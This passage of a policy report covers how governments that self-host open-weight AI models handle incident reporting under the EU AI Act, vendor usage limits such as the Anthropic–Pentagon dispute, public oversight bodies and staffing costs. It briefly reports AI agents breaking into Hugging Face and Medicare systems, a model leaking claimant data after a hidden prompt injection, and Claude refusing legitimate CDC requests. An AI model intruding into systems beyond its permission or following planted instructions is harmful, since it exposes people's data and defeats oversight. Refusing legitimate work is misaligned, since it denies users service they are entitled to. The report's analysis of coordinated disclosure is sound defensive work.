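The leak is plainly a personal-data breach. It could also be a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and protection of personal data is one of those rights. The definition also covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

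*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so an office in arrangement C should copy everything before it starts repairs. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

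It is less clear whether Article 73 covers the welfare office today. The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules but not this article, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026, at least for AI in regulated products. But the article that defines which listed uses count as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The European Union's grace period for unchanged older systems, which ends for public authorities in August 2030, may also apply. Together, these provisions may mean that for almost four years Article 73 does not require anyone to report serious incidents involving an assistant launched this year.

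It is also unclear from the wording of Article 73 whether it covers arrangement C. The article first addresses providers of systems "placed on the Union market", and a ministry that builds an assistant for its own staff hasn't placed it on any market. But a later paragraph also refers to systems "put into service", so the drafters probably didn't mean to leave such ministries out. Official guidance could settle the matter. The Act required it by August 2025, and the European Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that September.

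Public bodies may miss legal deadlines for reporting data breaches. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025) examined how the agency reported breaches to Australia's privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that, of the 165 breaches the agency reported over seven years, 117 reached the regulator 50 or more days after the agency became aware of them. OpenAI looks bad for taking 30 days to notify Services Australia after finding the Medicare intrusion, but the agency had often taken longer to report breaches to the regulator.

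### The agencies that nobody has to tell

The welfare office in arrangement C could meet all its notification duties, and the other twelve agencies might still not know about the incident. The office would warn the national computer emergency team within 24 hours, inform the data protection authority within 72 hours, write to the 450 claimants, and send the market surveillance authority a report within 15 days. None of these rules requires it to warn other users of the same weights or to tell the developer.

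Article 26 comes closest, because it requires a deployer to inform the provider. But in arrangement C the office is itself the system's provider, and the article doesn't mention the company that published the weights.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act puts duties on developers only if their models are classed as having systemic risk, and most of the small models that ministries use are unlikely to be in this category. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, but a developer can't report an incident it never hears of. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling downstream users about risks. Developers will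 find it difficult to tell those users if they have no list of them.

The authorities that receive the reports could pass them on. National AI authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission's draft guidance describes the reports as an early warning system that would help authorities spot harmful patterns. This would help if the reports named the exact model and someone compared them. But a data protection authority may record the leak as a misdirected letter, while the emergency team records it as an attack on a web form. A tax office could not tell from either record that its own model follows the same hidden instruction.

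Under arrangement A, the vendor can close this gap by changing the service. The team running a shared government platform can do the same for the ministries it serves, since they all use one installation. But Austria's platform team would have no particular reason to hear about a leak in Bulgaria, even if both countries ran the same weights.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point through which organisations could report both cyber incidents and data breaches. The proposal, accompanied by the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), would also give organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and would require them to report only high-risk breaches to the authority. The Parliament was still considering it in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A single form would save a small agency work during an incident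 and could make reports easier to match. But authorities would receive reports of fewer breaches, and the agency would still have no duty to warn other users of its model.

### Sharing incidents in 2026

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that collects cases from news reports around the world. In 2025 it also published a common reporting framework of 29 questions about what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved, so that countries' records can be compared. The European Commission says it aims to align its own template for reporting serious incidents with both. A monitor that relies on the news can't include a leak known only to the welfare office and its regulators, and the cases journalists cover are not typical of the rest.

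National computer emergency teams already receive reports from public bodies, and some now warn about AI. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) describes advice that the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, gave within days of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The directorate could respond quickly because the incident was public. Two months later, news of the Medicare intrusion took nine days to pass from one Australian agency to the government's AI Safety Institute.

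Australia has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Stone argues that OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework is not enough and wants companies to be legally required to disclose such incidents. That would help the victims of a company's agents more than users of open weights, where another government is often the first to learn of a flaw. The Centre for Future Generations proposes AI-specific incident monitoring and sharing threat intelligence across borders, which fits this problem better.

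Governments could borrow most of the procedures and institutions they need from software security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can report it privately to a coordinator, such as a national emergency team. The coordinator finds the affected suppliers, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes a notice with a unique number that anyone running the program can look up. CERT/CC, a long-established American coordinator, normally gives suppliers 45 days. NIS2 already requires each EU country to appoint such a coordinator, and ENISA runs a European database of flaws.

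The procedure would need some changes for model weights. The notice should identify the exact file by its hash and list known compressed and fine-tuned versions, because an agency may not realise that its model descends from the faulty one. It should also include measures agencies can take immediately, such as removing the model's access to a database, because corrected weights may take months or never arrive. The coordinator should send the hidden text that caused the leak privately to agencies that run the model, so they can test it, rather than publish it, because copying a prompt injection takes no programming skill. Emergency teams already label their warnings to show how widely recipients may share them.

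All this depends on the coordinator knowing whom to warn. A national emergency team could ask every public body to register which weights it runs and name a contact who can be reached quickly. If fifty agencies shared their reports this way, the average wait for a first warning in the earlier example would fall from 100 weeks to two. The list would also be valuable to an attacker, so the team would have to protect it.

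## Who checks a government that runs its own model

Warnings about faulty models help governments that want their systems to work properly. But a government can also do harm with a model that works as intended, for example by searching millions of private messages for critics. A vendor may be able to stop this by forbidding certain uses in its contract, refusing to supply the model, or reporting misuse. A government that runs open weights on its own servers avoids most of these limits, so regulators, auditors, courts and parliaments have to restrain it.

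### What a vendor can stop

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some of its cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft's own review supported parts of the report. Microsoft had not found the problem itself, and the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere before the company acted. Still, a supplier had refused to keep helping a government do something that no court had stopped.

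A vendor can enforce more limits on a model's use when it runs the model itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract with the Pentagon for classified work. OpenAI serves the model only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. If the Pentagon downloaded OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead, it could use them without any of these controls.

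Some open-weight licences restrict use. Meta's Llama terms forbid military uses, though Meta made an exception for US national security agencies in 2024. But a developer that can't see who is running its model can't easily tell when someone breaks the rules. An agency can also fine-tune a model to remove its trained refusals. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had good reasons to ask about diseases. An agency with open weights could have removed those refusals itself, but it could do the same for worse purposes.

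### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in e-mails that he thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

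On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

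Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but not to impose these penalties.

The evidence showed that Anthropic had no way to change Claude, shut it down or read what users typed once it was running on Pentagon systems, although the government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two bans and could not directly see whether the Pentagon respected them. Although the model was closed, it gave the Pentagon almost as much freedom from Anthropic's oversight as open weights would have.

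On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this 2018 law has a broader definition of risk. The majority held that it covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

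In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The California ruling remains in effect for the designation it covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

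The Pentagon moved classified AI work off Anthropic without waiting for the courts to resolve their dispute. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% had been moved, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight companies that agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. They include Nvidia and Reflection, whose deals show the Pentagon's interest in open models, according to To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work*.

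The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, made the Pentagon's position general policy. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also directs them to adapt commercial or open-source AI.

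### Should a company be able to say no?

The case for leaving the decision to governments is about authority. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a private company has no right to withhold a strategic technology from uses the state has found lawful, just as an electricity company can't cut off an arms factory because it disapproves of the weapons. Contractors also build their own systems on a vendor's model, so a change in the vendor's terms can disrupt all those systems. Grogan concludes that open weights suit governments best because no vendor can withdraw them and agencies can adapt them to secret data on isolated networks.

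Supporters of the Pentagon also argue that it couldn't plan around Anthropic's limits. A government lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse to do business with it, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

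In a democracy, this is a good argument about who should have the final say, but it is less reassuring about what they will decide, because "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers have concluded, sometimes in secret. OpenAI's published terms allow all lawful purposes, and rule out having its models independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. These terms don't support Grogan's further claim that OpenAI's limits were substantively identical to Anthropic's, and that the Pentagon must therefore have objected to the company rather than the limits.

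OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the weapons and surveillance rules in force when it was signed, even if the government later changes them. This could matter soon because the June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

Limits set by companies are most useful where public oversight is weak. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general (officials who investigate federal departments from within), including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. The board that reviews the privacy effects of counterterrorism programmes lost its quorum the same month. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. In these conditions, a company that knows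 how its model fails and is willing to lose a large customer can at least raise the alarm. Anthropic's refusal made a private contract negotiation public and put the e-mails before a court.

But Anthropic's limits show how little such a check may cover. The company chose them itself and loosened others during the negotiations. Its limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so it would not help an Austrian taxpayer. In 2024 OpenAI also removed its general ban on military use, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. A vendor's refusal can delay and embarrass a government, but will rarely stop it unless most of the capable vendors refuse.

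Governments can change their rules as fast as companies can change their terms. The June memorandum rescinded a 2024 memorandum, along with guidance that listed prohibited uses of AI. But voters can remove a president, while they have no vote on a company's terms of use. Company limits are therefore a useful extra safeguard, but a poor reason to keep a ministry dependent on a vendor if public bodies can inspect the ministry's system and order the ministry to stop using it.

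### Public checks in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems it lists. A welfare office, for example, would have to describe how it will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The office would then send the results to the national market surveillance authority. The authority doesn't have to approve them, so the office itself decides whether to start using the system.

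The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and a public authority must register its use, with a summary of the rights assessment. Journalists and claimants can then find out that the system exists. But entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the authorities can read. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties will have little practical effect before December 2027.

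Several bodies can examine a system after launch. The table gives their usual powers, which vary between countries.

| Body | What it can inspect | What it can do to a ministry | Can it fine a ministry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documents and data for high-risk systems; source code if other checks fall short | Order corrections or an end to use | Depends on national law |
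| Data protection authority | Any use of personal data, including servers and logs | Order changes, deletion or a halt | Depends on national law |
| Equality bodies and similar | AI Act documents for high-risk systems; they can ask for a technical test | Mostly recommend, or support a complaint | Usually not |
| Audit office | Spending, records and often the system itself | Publish findings | Usually not |
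| Court | Evidence from the parties, or that it orders them to produce | Overturn decisions, award compensation | Rarely |
| Parliament | Documents and testimony | Change the law or budget, remove ministers | No |

The data protection authority has the strongest direct powers over the tax office's assistant, because objections contain a lot of personal data and the authority's powers don't depend on whether the system is high-risk. It normally hears of a system before launch only if the ministry's own assessment finds a high risk that the ministry can't reduce.

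Germany and Austria generally exempt public authorities from data protection fines, but Bulgaria does not. In 2019 its regulator fined the National Revenue Agency 5.1 million leva (about €2.6 million) after a hacker stole data on millions of people. The agency, which appealed the fine, now runs an assistant on an open-weight model. Fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another, so an order to stop using the system can be a stronger threat.

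Self-hosting makes technical inspection easier in one respect, because an auditor can rerun a disputed case without negotiating with a vendor over trade secrets. But when the ministry runs the model alone (arrangement C), there may be no evidence outside government to check its account against. A vendor that hosts the model (arrangement A) may keep separate records that contradict the ministry's account.

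### The Dutch benefits inquiry

The Dutch tax administration ran its own risk model, a self-learning program much simpler than a language model, to pick out childcare benefit applications for officials to check. In a 2020 report, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality (Dutch or non-Dutch) as a risk indicator, although the tax administration didn't need this information to decide who was eligible. The administration had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In 2018 it still held data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier.

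The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. The model had stopped using nationality more than three years earlier. In the wider scandal, thousands of parents wrongly had to repay benefits, often because of harsh rules and officials' decisions rather than the model. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the families' treatment, and the government resigned in January 2021.

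The Dutch public bodies had real powers and used them, but too late for many parents. An inquiry into a language model could fail simply because it starts after the logs have been deleted. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping them is only six months.

Auditors can examine government algorithms before a scandal breaks. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime was likely. The audit office couldn't order them to stop using it, but it could publish the specific finding so that parliament could ask about it.

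Judges need specific evidence too. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, and the court held that the rules were too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. A ministry that refuses to explain its self-hosted model can lose a case for the same reason, but only if someone knows about the system and is able to sue.

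### What the national-security exclusion leaves out

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These systems are exempt from the Act's rights assessment, registration, inspections by market surveillance authorities, and bans on certain practices. As Constantin points out, a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract because it would have no AI regulator to appeal to. If an intelligence service runs an open-weight model by itself, there is also no contract to rely on.

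The exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for the purposes it names, so if an intelligence service lends its model to the police for criminal investigations, the Act covers that use. A government might still label a system as national security to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders would struggle to challenge the label if they didn't know the system existed.

The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent approval of bulk interception at the outset, supervision during it and review afterwards. Some countries also have specialist oversight bodies with security clearance, such as the Dutch CTIVD, which has direct access to the intelligence services' systems. For a secret model on government servers, a body like this is the most realistic replacement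 for a vendor's check, and it can see far more than Anthropic could at the Pentagon.

### When one ministry does everything

These checks work badly if the checkers answer to people who want the system to succeed. Austria's Chancellery promotes GovGPT and has set a target for the number of users, while BRZ runs it. If the Chancellery also supervised it and a test showed that the assistant was disclosing one taxpayer's details to another, the same minister would have to decide whether to suspend the service and miss the target, and might prefer to call the test inconclusive.

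Austria faced a similar problem with its data protection authority. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authority wasn't independent enough, and Austria changed the law. The authority's managing member was a federal official supervised by a superior, its office was part of the Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. The risk that officials would hold back was enough for the court, which didn't need to find that anyone had interfered.

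Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear safety regulator belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission later blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and in 2012 Japan moved supervision to a new body outside the ministry.

The ministry that promotes a government AI platform could leave daily operation to an IT agency, as Austria does, and supervision to a body that takes instructions from neither. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but relocating a team won't make it independent. The supervisory body's head needs a fixed term and protection from dismissal, parliament should set the body's budget, and the body should be able to publish findings and suspend a system without the minister's consent.

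Open weights would let such a supervisor run its own copy of the model and test it without warning the operator, which it cannot do with most closed models. It would also need any fine-tuned version and the operator's instructions to the model. If it also received a hash of each day's logs, it could detect later tampering while the taxpayers' files stayed with the IT agency.

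## Whether states can keep up the staff, money and skills

A supervisor that receives its own copy of a ministry's model needs people who can test it. The team that runs the model needs testers too, as well as engineers to install updates and someone on call at night. Both compete for the same few people with banks, software companies and AI developers, most of which pay more. A mid-sized European state can probably afford one good team that serves many ministries, but it would struggle to find enough people for a team in each. Much of the public money now going into AI testing pays for other work.

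### What the safety jobs require

Suppose an agency runs an open-weight assistant for 7,000 staff, about the number Bulgaria's tax authority is aiming for. A team of twelve could be divided as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| Role | Work | People |
|---|---|---|
| Platform engineers | Serving software, updates, backups | 4 |
| Model testers | Test sets, fine-tuning, comparing versions | 3 |
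| Security specialists | Filters, permissions, logs, incidents | 3 |
| Data protection lawyer | Legal assessments, breach reports | 1 |
| Head of service | Choosing versions, stopping the system | 1 |

The testers need spare graphics processors, because they can't try out a new version on machines that 7,000 people are using. They also need closed cases with known outcomes. Only the office that decided those cases has them, and someone there has to revise the set whenever the law changes.

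Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes five or six people, nearly half the team, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,600 of them. An AI office assistant rarely justifies that expense. The seven engineers and security specialists could instead each be on call one week in seven. Whoever is on call also needs written authority, which costs nothing to grant, to switch the assistant off.

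### A cost example

Take €120,000 a year for each specialist, including the employer's contributions, and €500,000 a year for computing. These are illustrative figures too.

12 × €120,000 + €500,000 = €1.94 million a year

That is about €277 for each of 7,000 users. If the same team and machines could serve 250,000 people, the cost would be about €8 each.

The €8 figure is too low because more users need more computing. At €2 an hour for a graphics processor, €500,000 rents about 28 of them all year, which is plausible for 7,000 people using a small model but not for 250,000. If computing costs grow in proportion to the number of users, they stay at €71 per user and the total comes to €77 per user. Each ministry also needs a few staff to test what it connects to the model. The table adds two such staff in each of forty ministries and compares the result with forty separate teams.

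| Set-up | Specialists | Cost a year | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, 7,000 users | 12 | €1.94 million | €277 |
| Shared, 250,000 users, same computing | 12 | €1.94 million | €8 |
| Shared, computing grows with users | 12 | €19.3 million | €77 |
| As above, plus two testers per ministry | 92 | €28.9 million | €116 |
| Forty separate teams, 250,000 users | 480 | €77.6 million | €310 |

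Even the most expensive shared version costs less than half as much as separate teams. The saving in staff probably matters more, since a finance ministry can find another €50 million more easily than it can find nearly 400 people who know how to maintain a language model.

Sharing also creates problems, because one failure can reach every ministry at once and local knowledge tends to disappear. A central tester can see that a draft is well written and cites a real paragraph of tax law, but may not know that the tax office stopped applying that paragraph to farmers two years ago. The eighty ministry testers in the example are there to catch such mistakes, but a budget office would cut their posts first because the assistant would keep running without them.

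### Institutes that test the most advanced models

The UK's AISI is the best-funded government testing body in the West. Its budget was £66 million in 2025–26, and the UK's science and technology department planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30 to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over four years, that would increase the planned yearly budget by half.

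The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May, and DSIT counts just over 100 technical staff. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. At that rate, salaries for 100 people would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of £60 million. Testing also takes a lot of computing. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate how well a model hacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

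CAISI, its American counterpart, gets far less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026 and that a bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire, and withdrew that too.

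| Institute | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £60 million a year planned, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 100 |
| United States | Up to $10 million for 2026 | – |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | – |
| Australia | A$29.9 million to set it up | – |

Little of this money helps a ministry that runs its own assistant. AISI concentrates on hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. If a ministry's assistant keeps misquoting a filing deadline, officials can't ask AISI to fix it, and probably shouldn't be able to. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns against overstretching the institute's technical staff and lists leading the public sector's use of AI among the jobs the institute should leave to others. That advice is sensible, but another team would then need funding to do that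 job.

The organisations that run shared government systems are much larger. BRZ, which runs Austria's GovGPT, employs well over 1,500 people, and Dataport in northern Germany has more than 5,000 employees and annual revenue above €1 billion. The UK's Government Digital Service received a budget increase of £117.2 million for 2026–27, according to DSIT, which is nearly twice AISI's planned budget for the year. These organisations already have server halls, security teams and on-call staff, but they also look after tax systems, registers and payment services, so their size is a poor guide to how many of their staff can test a language model.

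### Pay, vacancies and turnover

The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". The term implies that they will eventually leave. A country with fewer AI researchers and a less famous institute may not attract such people even temporarily.

Running a ministry's AI assistant takes less specialised skills. The €120,000 in the cost example would cover a salary of a little under €100,000, which will not attract people who train leading models but could attract a good systems engineer. But even ordinary technical posts are hard to fill. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in 2025 that the civil service had failed to fill about half the digital and data roles it advertised the year before.

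If a fifth of the twelve-person team leaves each year, and replacing each person takes nine to twelve months, as filling a new IT post did in Munich, two posts will be empty on average, leaving ten people. A ministry with a team of three would be fully staffed much of the time, but if its only tester resigned, it could be without one for most of a year.

CAISI shows how leadership turnover can disrupt a testing body. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on certain AI systems, though it did publish its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. In November it still had no permanent leader, and officials had recently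 asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). A foreign ministry that relies on free American test results has no say in whether they continue.

### Four ways to obtain capacity

A government can employ the specialists itself, share them with other states, pay a contractor, or buy a closed model that runs inside the country and leave more of the work to the vendor.

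| Way | Working example | What the government still has to do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central public team | BRZ and GovGPT, Austria | Everything, including recruitment | Depends on one budget and one set of staff |
| Paid support for open weights | INSAIT and the Bulgarian tax authority | Test on its own cases, check the contractor's work | Few firms may be able to take over |
| Pooling between states | AISI's testing tool, Inspect | Local tests, installation, incidents | No partner has to put national needs aside |
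| Closed model hosted locally | OpenAI for Germany, announced for 2026 | Test on its own cases, manage access | The vendor controls the licence and later versions |

A central team gives the government the most control and lets staff learn from every ministry's mistakes, but one bad budget can easily damage it. Austria's cabinet approved no extra money for its shared platform, so BRZ has to pay for the specialists from existing funds or charge ministries for them.

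Pooling works best for resources that are free to copy, such as software. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. In June 2026 AISI released more of its evaluation software. A small state that adopts these tools saves months of programming. The UK also plans to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

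Sharing staff is harder, because if forty agencies in five countries report a fault on the same morning, each government will want the joint team to start with its own agencies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, argues that any attempt by middle powers to build an alternative to the American and Chinese AI industries would face serious collective action problems. Each country would gain from a joint effort but is tempted to let the others pay or to make a separate deal with Washington. A shared test set in a dozen languages would be a more modest start and would still be useful if one partner dropped out.

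A state outside the pool can also cause pooling to fail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI got its access back after 17 days. This problem doesn't arise with published weights, so AISI could have tested GLM-5.3 throughout.

Hosting a closed model locally requires the fewest specialists, so its advocates can fairly call it the most realistic choice for a state that has trouble hiring. For example, under OpenAI for Germany, which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run OpenAI's models for public bodies in German data centres, using Microsoft's technology. The government would get local data storage and leave much of the testing and repair to the companies.

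A vendor cut off from its model, as Anthropic was at the Pentagon, can't watch for misuse or quickly send out a new filter. A vendor that stays connected can do both, but an order from Washington could interrupt that work. A ministry might reasonably accept this risk for drafting letters but not for paying pensions.

### Could a second supplier take over?

A support contract protects a government from dependence on one company only if another company could do the work. Open weights help because any firm may download the same model under a permissive licence, whereas only the vendor or its partners can support a closed one. Parts of the market are already competitive. For example, Red Hat sells support for the vLLM serving software, and other firms can build a business on the same code.

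The published weights are only a small part of what a new contractor needs to take over a government AI system. After three years, a tax office's assistant may consist of a fine-tuned model, the material used to fine-tune it, several pages of instructions, filters, permissions, a few thousand test cases and a list of past failures. If the old contractor owns these or never wrote them down, the new one has to start almost from the beginning. The contract should give the government all of these in a form that others can use.

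The government can check this by paying another company once a year to rebuild the system from those files on separate machines and run the tests. If the results match, the contractor is replaceable. If the company can't start the model, the government learns of the problem before it needs to replace the contractor.

This exercise wouldn't reveal everything. INSAIT knows things about BgGPT that no successor could get from the files, and few other organisations have its experience with Bulgarian. A government that uses a widely supported model almost unaltered will find a replacement supplier more easily. For testing work, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a partial remedy. The UK's accreditation service would certify firms that can evaluate models for critical uses, and public bodies could choose from the list, though this would not help much if only one or two firms were on it.

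In October 2026, Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* reported that the German federal government was withdrawing from a project with Mistral and SAP. The digital ministry denied this and said the cooperation was continuing unchanged, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026). Even if the report was false, it would leave an agency that depended on the project wondering who could take over.

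### What public open-source offices have achieved

Governments have some experience of building public teams around software they don't own. An open source programme office, for example, helps the rest of an organisation choose, use and publish open-source software. *Public Sector Open Source Program Offices* (Linåker, Nummelin Carlberg and O'Riordan, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people from 16 such offices in Europe and sorts the offices into six types.

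| Type of office | Staff | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| National government | 3–70 | Help public bodies across the country |
| Single institution | 2–4 | Help one body, such as a tax administration |
| Local government | 3–30 | Help a city or region, often by building software |
| Association | 1–10 | Run joint projects for its members, who pay fees |
| Academic | 2–10 | Help researchers publish their software |
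| Independent organisation | 25 | Help the public sector from outside |

Most of these offices are far too small to run an AI service. A team of three can explain a licence or keep a catalogue of reusable software, but it can't test a model and answer calls at night. According to the study, limited resources often restrict both direct help to public bodies and formal training. The French national office doesn't systematically track the use of open source because it lacks the staff, although such figures could help it argue for more money.

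Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty (ZenDiS) maintains openDesk, a set of office tools that combines existing open-source programs such as Nextcloud for files and Element for chat. It sends improvements back to the companies and communities behind those programs, so it doesn't have to maintain separate versions of them. It also runs a site where public bodies share code. In 2025 the German armed forces' IT company signed a seven-year agreement to use openDesk, and the International Criminal Court decided to move to it from Microsoft's software. Gerke reports in *OpenDesk erhält agentische KI* that a federal trial added AI agents to openDesk in October 2026. The agents will bring the problems of hidden instructions and of testing permissions.

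The Sovereign Tech Agency, also German, pays the people who maintain widely used software components. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, including Log4j, whose flaw caused the Log4Shell emergency. Agencies that run open-weight models benefit indirectly, since their servers contain many of these components. Both organisations show that a government can pay for maintenance without owning the software, but neither has yet shown that this works for model weights, which are much harder to correct.

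### The EU's Open Source Strategy

The European Commission adopted its Open Source Strategy on 3 June 2026, as part of the package that Henna Virkkunen wanted adopted quickly after the suspension of Fable 5. The strategy aims to mobilise €2 billion over seven years. Its most relevant proposal is a "maintenance instrument" to fund the upkeep and security of essential open-source components. It also proposes a foundation to look after software that the EU has developed or paid for, and training for civil servants. The Commission will also recognise its own staff who contribute to open-source projects, according to its *Commission boosts open and interoperable digital ecosystems for public administrations* (2026).

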